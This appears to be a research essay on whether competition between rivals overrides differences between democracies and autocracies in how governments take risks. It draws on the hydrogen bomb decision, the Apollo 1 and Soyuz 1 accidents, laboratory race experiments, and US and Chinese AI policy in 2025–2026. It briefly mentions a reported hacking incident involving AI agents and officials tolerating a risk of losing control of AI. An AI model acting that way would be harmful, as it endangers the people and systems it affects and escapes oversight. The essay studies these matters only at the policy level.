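| Supporters and opponents agree that the Soviet Union could probably build the weapon | Expected | Expected, since Congress feared the same thing |
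| The Joint Chiefs call a Soviet monopoly "intolerable" in a secret memorandum | Expected | Likely, since armed forces usually want powerful new weapons |
| Truman tells Lilienthal that Soviet behaviour leaves no choice | Likely | Likely, since it is the easiest reason to give |
| Truman tells Lilienthal that publicity has ruled out a quiet examination | Unlikely | Likely |
| Secretary of State Dean Acheson says pressure from Congress makes delay unfeasible | Less likely | Likely |

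The first three finds hardly separate the explanations. The fourth does, because in it Truman gives a less flattering reason than national defence. In November, Senator Edwin Johnson had mentioned the secret project on television. Truman told Lilienthal that without this leak the government could have examined the issues calmly, but that there was now so much excitement that he had to go ahead. If this remark was three times as likely under the regime explanation, it moves even odds to 3 to 1 in favour of that explanation. Acheson's comment does not raise them to 9 to 1, because the two remarks are not independent. Acheson made his less than an hour before seeing Truman, and the two men had been discussing the problem for months.

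Democratic accountability seems to have made this decision hastier, which fits the argument that voters may punish a leader for looking weak. Secrecy probably strengthened the effect. Anyone could understand the charge that Truman had let the Soviet Union get ahead, but the scientists who thought the bomb was a mistake could not make their case in public. Late in January, Truman refused to show the scientists the Joint Chiefs' criticism of their report, on the ground that it was confidential advice to the president. Congress and the press could therefore punish him for waiting much more easily than for acting rashly.

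A president free of Congress might still have built the hydrogen bomb. After Truman's announcement, officials learned that Klaus Fuchs had been spying for the Soviet Union. The defence secretary proposed an all-out programme on 24 February, and The New York Review of Books describes a secret order for one early the next month. Because the order was secret, it could not reassure voters, so fear of Soviet progress explains it better, though McMahon's committee also wanted speed. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman never had much doubt about what he would have to decide. Most plausibly, Soviet progress would have been enough to start the programme eventually, and domestic politics explains why Truman started it in January without the review.

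Stalin's government ordered a hydrogen bomb on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. Two very different regimes made the same choice within a month. But Soviet physicists had been working on designs since 1948, and Stalin was reacting to a public American commitment. The Soviet order shows that an unconstrained leader would build the weapon under that pressure, but it doesn't show whether he would have done so if Truman had held back.

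### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

In 1967 both superpowers lost astronauts while racing to the Moon. On 27 January a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in their Apollo spacecraft during a launch rehearsal. On 24 April Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed.

| | Apollo 1 | Soyuz 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule pressure | First crewed Apollo flight due on 21 February; President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade | No Soviet crew had flown since March 1965, while the Americans had flown ten crewed Gemini missions |
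| Known defects | Cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material; over a hundred significant engineering changes unfinished when the spacecraft reached NASA | Serious failures in all three earlier attempts to fly the spacecraft without a crew |
| Who could object | Astronauts, engineers and contractors inside the programme; Congress, if it knew of the problems | Cosmonauts, engineers and a state commission; no independent legislature or press |
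| What followed | Published investigation and congressional hearings; no crewed Apollo flight for 20 months | Secret investigation; no crewed Soyuz flight for 18 months |

In the American case, some people had warned of the danger. The Apollo crew complained in August 1966 about flammable material in the cabin, and an executive at General Electric wrote to the spacecraft's manager, Joseph Shea, about the risk of fire. But NASA had used pure oxygen on all its Mercury and Gemini flights without losing a crew, and its managers did not classify the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket carried no fuel. They had safer options, such as using a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the ground. Weight, simplicity and past success influenced their choice of pure oxygen as much as the schedule did, so the haste of the space race explains only part of the risk.

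The Soviet decision looks more like a risk taken knowingly. The first uncrewed Soyuz lost control of its orientation in orbit, the second burned on the launch pad, and the third came down with a hole in its heat shield. Waiting for a successful test flight before risking a crew was the obvious safer option. Yet the fault that killed Komarov seems to have been new. Investigators concluded that the main parachute had stuck in its container, and some engineers later blamed a manufacturing mistake. The argument that the launch was reckless depends on the earlier failures, and it would be just as strong if Komarov had landed safely.

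The most famous claims about Soyuz 1 are disputed. *Starman* (1998), a biography of Yuri Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, reports that engineers had listed 203 faults, that a memo about them never reached the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and that the pilot, Vladimir Komarov, refused to withdraw because Gagarin, his backup, would have died in his place. Much of this comes from the recollections of one former KGB officer, and the historian Asif Siddiqi has questioned it. Later articles that repeat the story rely on the same testimony, so they are not independent evidence. Another story, that Komarov cursed the engineers as he fell, does not match the Soviet transcripts of his conversations, although those may be incomplete. Accounts also differ over how hard party leaders pushed for a launch before May Day.

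Pressure from the rival differed from pressure from the schedule. Kennedy had set the American deadline in response to Soviet successes, but by January 1967 it was a promise to American voters. The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 three months after the Apollo fire had halted American flights. If fear of falling further behind had been the main motive, the halt should have made it easier to wait for one more test. But the halt also gave the Soviet programme a chance to regain the lead, so the timing is only weak evidence against that motive.

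The similar pauses after the two accidents are weak evidence that competition overrode regime effects, because both governments had leaders who answered to others. Brezhnev was no personalist dictator, since the colleagues who had removed Khrushchev could have removed him too. The comparison reveals little about how an unconstrained regime would behave.

The cases differ more clearly in what outsiders learned afterwards. In February 1967 Senator Walter Mondale questioned NASA's leaders about a critical review of the Apollo contractor's work, which an Air Force general had completed in December 1965. Congress could have objected before the fire but did not know about the review. After three men died, it used its powers to get the information. By contrast, Soviet citizens got a short announcement about tangled parachute lines.

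### Stated reasons, closed archives and famous cases

Leaders often cite a rival to justify something they wanted anyway. Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, had been working on it since 1942, so his warnings about the Soviet Union in 1949 are poor evidence of his motives. The best check is dated documents from before the rival's advance. If an official's position changed when news of the advance arrived, as Manley said the military's did, systemic pressure becomes a more plausible cause. Private statements are usually better evidence than speeches, and officials who lost interest in a project when the rival slowed down are also worth looking for.

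Later testimony needs similar care. In 1954, at a hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that the advisers' opposition to the hydrogen bomb had not been unqualified and permanent. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that a lawyer then read out the words "a super bomb should never be produced" from the statement Oppenheimer had signed in 1949. Oppenheimer conceded that the statement opposed the programme, not just a crash effort. He had an obvious reason to soften his earlier view in 1954, so the 1949 text is much better evidence of that view.

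Archives are a harder problem because they are usually more complete for democracies. A missing document counts against an explanation only if somebody would have written it, kept it and let researchers see it. A briefing by TASO, a British education research charity, repeats an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, in which failing to feel any change in your pocket is good evidence that you have none. The same reasoning applies to an archive only if the researcher can search all of it.

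Suppose that when a leader overrules safety officials, there is an 80% chance that somebody records their protest. In an open archive, where a researcher has a 90% chance of finding a record that exists, the chance of finding one after an overruling is 72%. The researcher therefore has a 28% chance of finding nothing if the leader overruled the officials and a 100% chance if nobody protested, so finding nothing favors the second explanation by about 3.6 to 1. In a closed archive, where the researcher has only a 10% chance of finding a record that exists, finding nothing favors that explanation by less than 1.1 to 1.

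Treating both silences alike would make it look as if nobody in secretive governments objected. A democracy can also look more reckless than its rival because its files contain hundreds of warnings that the rival would have hidden. Hidden accidents add to the distortion, as in Nedelin's case. The Soviet Union kept secret until 1986 that the cosmonaut trainee Valentin Bondarenko had died in March 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber.

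When one government's archive is open and the other's is closed, researchers should compare evidence that exists for both, such as launch dates, the results of uncrewed tests and the time between a failure and the next crewed flight. Other countries' intelligence files can fill some of the gaps. If the closed archive might still contain decisive evidence, researchers should keep the odds of each explanation close to their initial estimate, even if the open archive supports a detailed account of the other government's decisions.

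Famous disasters are also a poor guide to how often governments gamble. Suppose one country takes the risky option in 5 of 50 launch decisions, another does so in 5 of 10, and one gamble in five kills somebody. Each country would have about one fatal accident. A historian who compared only the accidents would miss the fivefold difference in the rate of risk-taking.

To avoid this, the researcher should list every comparable decision before choosing which to study, and include gambles that succeeded and cases in which a government chose not to take the risk. The Moon race provides an example of each from late 1968. In December the United States sent three men around the Moon on Apollo 8, the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, although several engines had failed on the rocket's previous test flight. It did so partly because of reports that the Soviet Union might soon send its own crew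 around the Moon. The Soviet Union had a spacecraft for that mission and a chance to launch it before Apollo 8. But in November an uncrewed version, Zond 6, had lost cabin pressure and crashed on its return, and the Soviet managers decided not to send a crew.

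## Experiments with people in simulated races

Researchers can put people into a simulated race and randomly assign who starts behind, whereas they can't rerun the Moon race with the Soviet Union further ahead. They can also randomly assign how a rival behaves, how dangerous the fast option is, and rules such as a veto or a vote to remove the leader. Because assignment is random, any other differences between the groups should be due to chance.

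*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) used this approach to study shifting power. A side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so the other side has a reason to fight now. This problem sharply increased conflict in the laboratory.

No experiment can assign a whole political regime to its participants. A regime includes a party or parliament, security services, a press and the years a leader spent getting to the top, and a short game can reproduce only one or two of its rules.

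### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Unsafe also earned slightly more than Safe in every round.

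Only a player who won or tied risked losing all earnings from the race. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The expected earnings of players who never change their choice show why the rival's conduct matters:

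| Rival's choice | Always Safe earns | Always Unsafe earns (10% maximum) | Always Unsafe earns (60%) | Always Unsafe earns (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Under the 10% maximum, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Under the higher maximums, a player choosing between these two plans does best by matching the rival. A player who copies a rival's Unsafe choice may therefore be calculating sensibly rather than acting from fear of falling behind.

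Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round in nine was enough to win. That one round raised expected earnings from 59 points to about 103 under the 60% maximum and 99 under the 90% maximum. These figures are so close that players who planned to take only a small lead had little reason to treat the two levels of danger differently.

### Planned tests and later findings

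Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both maximums, and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict how they played in the race.

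The researchers added the 10% maximum after seeing how players behaved under the other two. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than in the other groups (one of the paper's captions reverses the direction). But the groups played on different dates, so players were not randomly assigned to a level of danger. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were not significant.

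The paper's main findings come from analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. The analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 players, from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the coefficient for the opponent's previous choice of Unsafe was 0.61 to 0.64 in the fullest models, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

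The size of this effect depends on the model. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The baselines may have absorbed some real copying, because two players who copy each other can settle into lasting Unsafe play.

The evidence that falling behind drives Unsafe choices is weaker than the title suggests. In the fullest model, the effect of race position depends on what both players did in the previous round:

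| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 34% higher |
| Player chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | 16% lower |
| Both chose Unsafe | 19% lower |

The 34% increase is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant without each player's first choice (p = 0.11). In the simpler models, which estimate one effect of position for all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

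### Who is copying whom?

The experiment did not assign the opponent's conduct or race position, since both resulted from the players' choices. Suppose Ann always chooses Unsafe and Ben copies her last move, while in another pair Carl always chooses Safe and Dana copies him. A regression on both pairs would make all four seem to respond to their opponents' last moves, although Ann and Carl never do. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their coefficients are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next.

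Race position has a similar problem. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those who are behind have usually chosen Safe more often and may be more cautious to begin with. Assigning head starts at random would solve this, and pairing players with a rival that follows a fixed schedule would show who responds to whom.

### From players to governments

Every player in this experiment had one rival and competed for the same prize. The researchers conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, but they did not test a group under less pressure. To estimate how much such a policy would help, they would need a group with a smaller prize or no rival.

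In the game, a setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A serious AI accident could harm both countries, so a government that developed AI carefully would still be exposed to its rival's mistakes. Players could also escape the danger entirely by losing the race, but a government might regard losing as the worst outcome.

Finally, the players had no voters, party colleagues or teammates who could punish a bad gamble, so the experiment cannot measure a regime gap. It provides some evidence of how individuals respond to the state of a race, but none about whether accountable leaders respond differently.

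### Adding voters and dictators

Other experiments have assigned groups different rules for making decisions. In *Governance and Group Conflict*, Kölle (2020) divided 354 students into groups of three that spent tokens to compete for a prize. In some groups, each member proposed an amount and everyone had to spend the middle proposal. In others, a randomly chosen dictator decided. Spending did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, and both kinds of group spent more than groups whose members decided individually. But spending is not the same as risk-taking, and voters in this game set the policy directly instead of judging a leader.

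In *Democracy and War Effort*, Bausch (2017) varied how groups in a laboratory selected their leaders. Democratic leaders were more likely than autocratic ones to choose a conflict over a negotiated settlement, although their groups punished them more often for losing. An earlier simulation by Bausch had given the opposite result. According to Peace Science Digest's *Democracies, Domestic Politics, and War*, the simulated democratic leaders avoided difficult wars because a defeat could cost them re-election. That result depended on the simulation's assumptions about leaders, and the people in the laboratory did not behave as those assumptions predicted.

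Accountability can also work through how real politicians expect voters to react. For *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) described a crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and randomly varied what they learned about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they thought defying the public would hurt them politically. Accountability may therefore make leaders more or less willing to use force, depending on what voters want.

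In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposed AI rules. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This preference was among the strongest in the United States and was not statistically significant in China (p = 0.07). The difference could be a regime effect, but the preference was also modest in India, a democracy. The experiment randomly varied the rules' features, but not the countries people lived in or the threat from a rival.

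A rival may weaken this caution. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, rising to 53% if they believed another country was doing so. The same people seem to have answered both questions, so the second may have prompted some to reconsider. Building such weapons is also not necessarily risky. Still, if leaders follow such shifts in public opinion, a foreign threat could narrow the gap between regimes by reducing voters' objections.

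### A design that crosses pressure with accountability

A test of the override claim must vary both pressure and accountability, and none of these experiments does. The Safe-or-Unsafe race could be adapted for this by having teams of three play it. A lottery would choose each team's leader, and a setback would cost all three members their earnings. In half the teams, the teammates could vote to remove the leader after any round, and a removed leader would forfeit the bonus.

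Each team would start with 3 steps and see the rival's first three moves before making its own. In the low-pressure condition, the rival has chosen Safe three times and is level with the team. In the high-pressure condition, it has chosen Unsafe three times and is 1.5 steps ahead. The rival's moves could come from recordings of earlier players so that the team cannot influence them. The researchers should tell the teams this.

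| | Rival level after three Safe moves | Rival ahead after three Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates can remove the leader | A | B |
| Nobody can remove the leader | C | D |

Each letter stands for the share of leaders who choose Unsafe in their first decision. Later decisions are less useful for the main test because they depend on what has already happened in the race.

The override claim passes the test if the whole 95% confidence interval for D − B, the gap under high pressure, lies within 5 percentage points of zero. The researchers also need to find a gap under low pressure, C − A, because otherwise pressure would have no gap to override.

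If 40% of leaders chose Unsafe in both high-pressure cells, the study would need about 2,000 teams in each of those cells for an 80% chance of passing the test. It would also need 200 teams in each low-pressure cell for the same chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20%. In total, the study would need about 13,200 people. Paying them at the rates Fernández Domingos and Han offered, £2 each plus a bonus of up to £5, would cost between £26,000 and £92,000.

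Choosing leaders by lottery leaves out how leaders gain power, a process that Weeks thought favours more forceful people in personalist regimes. To include this selection effect, the researchers could let some teams elect their leaders and, in others, give the job to whoever picked the riskiest gamble beforehand.

Paid volunteers may also behave differently from officials, who are much harder to recruit. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. This was a survey, but a future experiment could ask officials whether they would release a system before its safety tests were complete. It could randomly vary whether they are told that a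 rival is a year ahead or that the two countries are level, and whether a legislative committee would review their decision. With 111 officials split across the four groups, however, the estimated effect of committee review among those told the rival is ahead would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 26 percentage points.

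## Evidence that could settle the question for AI

Only the United States and China are close to the lead in advanced AI, so researchers cannot compare hundreds of pairs of states as they do for military conflict. The two countries also differ in both regime and position in the race. American companies have the strongest models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. An American president faces elections, courts and Congress, while nobody outside the Communist Party can remove Xi Jinping, and it is unclear whether anybody inside it could. If China cut short a safety test, it could be because it wanted to catch up or because nobody would punish a mistake.

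Private firms complicate the comparison further, because they make many of the risky choices themselves. They also compete with firms in their own country, and would even if the rivalry between the two states ended. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote that delaying a model's training would be pointless because other companies would develop theirs anyway.

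Expert surveys do not separate firms from states either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, including a race between AI developers "or state-like actors". On average, the experts gave this race a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody added new safeguards. With practical safeguards, the figure fell to between 5% and 10%. The experts evidently think safeguards would help even during a race, but their estimates don't show which governments would adopt them.

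### Whether a race makes governments take more risks

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing would make governments less careful. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who cannot accept lagging behind a rival might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI. The warning is not evidence that any officials have tolerated such a risk.

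Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the race has fully begun. They see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before the United States, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China. In their view, much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies that lobby against regulation. If so, part of the pressure that American officials feel comes from domestic politics, which would make it a post-treatment control.

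Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that a pause can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer a catastrophe. A state whose rival pauses does better by pausing too if:

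C ≥ W·(1 − e^(−B))·q / (1 − s) − 1

C is the cost of the catastrophe, measured against the value of winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything. The chance that a racing winner stays in control is s, or 85%, and q is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. If the rival races, the state does better by pausing if:

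C ≥ s·W·(e^B − 1)·q / (1 − s) − 1

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these formulas give the following thresholds for C:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | Leader pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | Laggard pauses even if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
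| 88% | Any cost | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, so C is 2. When neither state leads, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning, both states race, but at 88% the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Roussel and colleagues write that racing is most tempting near parity. With these settings, however, the temptation in their formulas peaks at a moderate lead. Racing is the only stable outcome for costs up to 1.6 when the states are level, and up to 3.1 when the leader has a 79% chance of winning.

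The model does not include regime type, yet two identical governments can behave in opposite ways because one is ahead, so if the United States paused while China raced, the difference would not be evidence of a regime effect. Regimes could still matter through C, since a leader who hears from worried scientists or fears voters may think a catastrophe would be worse. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out domestic politics, such as the four-year presidential cycle.

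They think governments increasingly recognize the danger, and cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. But his successor revoked that order in January 2025, so a government's estimate of C can also fall.

### DeepSeek-R1 and a new president on the same day

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model performed about as well as leading American ones. A week later, the American chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. A rival had caught up sooner than investors expected, so R1 looks like a good natural experiment on the United States.

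But Donald Trump became president again on the day of R1's release and revoked Biden's order within hours. His party had promised this in its July 2024 platform, so the revocation was not a response to R1. The House Science Committee (2026) dates the order that replaced Biden's policy to 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell.

These events happened so close together that their exact dates matter. In one passage, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) places DeepSeek's breakthrough in "early January 2025". A researcher who relied on that date could mistake the revocation for a reaction to the breakthrough.

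Later American measures are also hard to attribute to R1. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the administration wrote in its July 2025 plan that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The administration had already called for such a plan in the order of 23 January, so R1 could have influenced its contents but not the decision to write it.

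The revocation is more useful as evidence about a change of government. The rivalry with China was much the same on 20 January as it had been the day before, yet American policy changed at once, so who governed clearly mattered. But this was an effect of the leader and his party rather than of the regime, since Trump governed under the same constitution as Biden.

R1 reduced the pressure on China by showing that Chinese companies could compete. Singer and Sheehan argue that the Chinese government loosens its rules when it feels behind and tightens them when it feels strong. They report that after R1, provincial officials began screening DeepSeek's investors and that some of the company's staff gave up their passports. These measures protect secrets but do not make the models safer. China also adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, but regulators had published a draft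 the previous September, before R1.

### ChatGPT and China's first rules on generative AI

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Singer and Sheehan describe the release as a shock to Chinese officials, who had believed China was level with or ahead of the United States in important areas of AI. China's leader and institutions stayed the same, so the release is better timed than R1's for separating systemic pressure from regime effects.

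China's first response was strict. In April 2023 its internet regulator published draft rules that required the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final rules, published in July, were softer. It is tempting to conclude that the race made China drop safeguards, but other causes could explain the change:

| Rival cause | Evidence for it | How to check |
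|---|---|---|
| Weak economy | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | See whether regulators also relaxed rules for industries without a strong foreign rival |
| American chip controls | Imposed in October 2022, before ChatGPT | See whether officials mentioned chips or ChatGPT when they asked for changes |
| Public protests | Demonstrations against Covid lockdowns in November and December 2022 | See whether other political controls loosened at the same time |
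| Lobbying | Scholars and companies, including Baidu, asked for softer rules | Compare the changed clauses with their proposals |
| Normal drafting | Regulators may begin with stricter rules than they expect to keep | Compare other drafts with their final versions |

Some evidence supports the last explanation. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that China's rules on AI companions also softened overall between the December 2025 draft and the final version of April 2026. If Chinese drafts usually soften by a similar amount, the change in 2023 needs no special explanation.

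The conclusion also depends on the starting point. China's July rules were looser than its April draft, but they still placed obligations on developers that had not existed in November 2022. The draft's strictest clauses were mostly about controlling information, so dropping them was a political risk for the party but may have had little effect on the danger of an accident or loss of control.

Singer and Sheehan think the economy and confidence in Chinese technology moved together until 2025, which made it hard to tell which one drove policy. DeepSeek's R1 then made officials more confident while the economy remained weak. If China keeps tightening its AI rules in a weak economy, its position in the AI race is the more likely cause. By their own account, the two also diverged between 2017 and 2020, when growth was about 6.5% but officials still thought China had to catch up. Regulation was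 light in those years, which fits the idea that position matters more than growth, but there was also much less AI to regulate.

### Claude Mythos

A third surprise is easier to interpret because it came in spring 2026, when neither the United States nor China changed its leader. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious software flaws by itself. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes how Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave a limited version to selected companies, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their systems.

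Chinese experts and officials took Anthropic's Mythos model seriously. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), from a Chinese state-linked institute, describes a "startling breakthrough moment". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the minister of state security named Mythos as a sign of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) says that China praised openness in public but feared this closed model in private.

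The Mythos announcement was only partly a surprise, because leaked documents had revealed that Anthropic was preparing a larger type of model. Chinese agencies were also already worried about AI. AI Safety in China lists official warnings in February and March 2026 about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. A study should subtract this earlier trend. The AI companion rules provide a useful placebo test. Regulators issued them on 10 April, three days after the announcement, but had published the draft in December, so a method that attributes the rules to Mythos is unreliable.

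Mythos was the only shock for just a short period. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that by 7 May journalists were asking the Chinese foreign ministry about possible AI talks with the United States. On 12 June, according to Fudan University, the American government required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anything China did after that date could be a response to the restriction rather than to Mythos.

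China's later behaviour was mixed. In July, Zafar (2026) reported in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to the companies' models. But ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that two strong Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, came out that summer without visible scrutiny.

The main difficulty is that China learned from Mythos both that the United States was further ahead, which might make China hurry, and that advanced AI was more dangerous, which might make it careful. If China's policy hardly changed, the two effects could have cancelled out. Americans learned about the danger without also learning that a rival had pulled further ahead, because the breakthrough was their own.

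The American government became more cautious about AI. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. PPC Land points out that Trump had abolished a similar review 17 months earlier. The president and the constitution had not changed, so a new leader or regime can't explain the reversal. Evidence of danger is the most likely reason, though it may have influenced the White House through public opinion.

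Early drafts of Trump's AI executive order asked for 90 days of access and the final order for 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Competition with China and pressure from companies could each explain the cut. An Associated Press story in Newsday reports that Trump postponed an earlier signing because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. PPC Land also cites industry objections, including from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI.

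Both governments published or circulated a demanding draft, softened it after companies objected, and still ended up with more oversight than before. This similarity could support the override claim, but it could equally mean that companies have influence in both countries.

### Outcomes to record

Five outcomes are specific enough to choose in advance:

| Outcome | What to record | How it could mislead |
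|---|---|---|
| Testing time before release | Days between an outside tester's first access and the public release | Testers may receive a weaker version or have nothing to do for part of the time |
| Rules waived or added | Every requirement in force before the surprise, in the draft and in the final text | A softened draft can still be stricter than the old rules |
| Powers of testing bodies | Whether the body can demand access, publish its findings and stop a release | A body may never use its powers |
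| Delayed releases | Planned and actual dates, who ordered the delay and why | A shortage of chips can also cause delays |
| Incident disclosure | Days between an accident and the first public report, and who made it | An open country may seem to have more accidents |

Testing time comes closest to measuring risk-taking, but researchers have to decide which release ends the count. BGR Group describes the American limit as up to 30 days before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, whereas Newsday describes vetting for up to a month before public release. If a model spent 30 days with the government and then 60 with partners, its testing time would be 30 days if the count ended at the partner release and 90 if it ended at the public release.

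The Chinese figures need similar care. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests in its title that China already has a way to control releases. Singer and Sheehan report that companies filed 238 generative AI services with the regulator in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. But the regulator mainly checked political content, and ChinaTalk sees no sign that the government monitors releases for cyber or biological capabilities. A long wait for approval therefore doesn't show that the regulator tested a service carefully for safety.

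A testing body's name is weak evidence of its powers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. A researcher would still have to find out whether it can delay a release. Releases can also be delayed for reasons other than caution. Singer and Sheehan suggest that a shortage of advanced chips may have held up DeepSeek-R2.

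For each outcome, researchers should also record whether a company or the government made the decision. A study of states should include the government's choice of a 30-day review, but Anthropic's choice to withhold Mythos belongs in a study of firms.

### The White House accord and China's export list

Two measures from the autumn of 2026 show that the same facts can easily fit both explanations. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies accepted deadlines for carrying it out. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's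 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

A systemic explanation could be that the government avoided binding rules because they might help China. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists keeping America's lead and cybersecurity among the purposes of the June order. A regime explanation could be that an elected president acted because the public was alarmed, or chose voluntary rules because the companies wanted them. The vice president's praise for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, reported in Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026), fits both explanations.

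The accord also came a month after OpenAI published a report on a hacking incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. News of that danger could have led to the accord without any change in the race or in domestic politics.

Researchers should not yet count the accord as caution, because hiring an auditor does not by itself make a model safer. They will need to see whether auditors get enough access to find problems, and whether anyone delays a release when an auditor finds one. If companies missed deadlines mainly after Chinese breakthroughs, systemic pressure would be a plausible reason.

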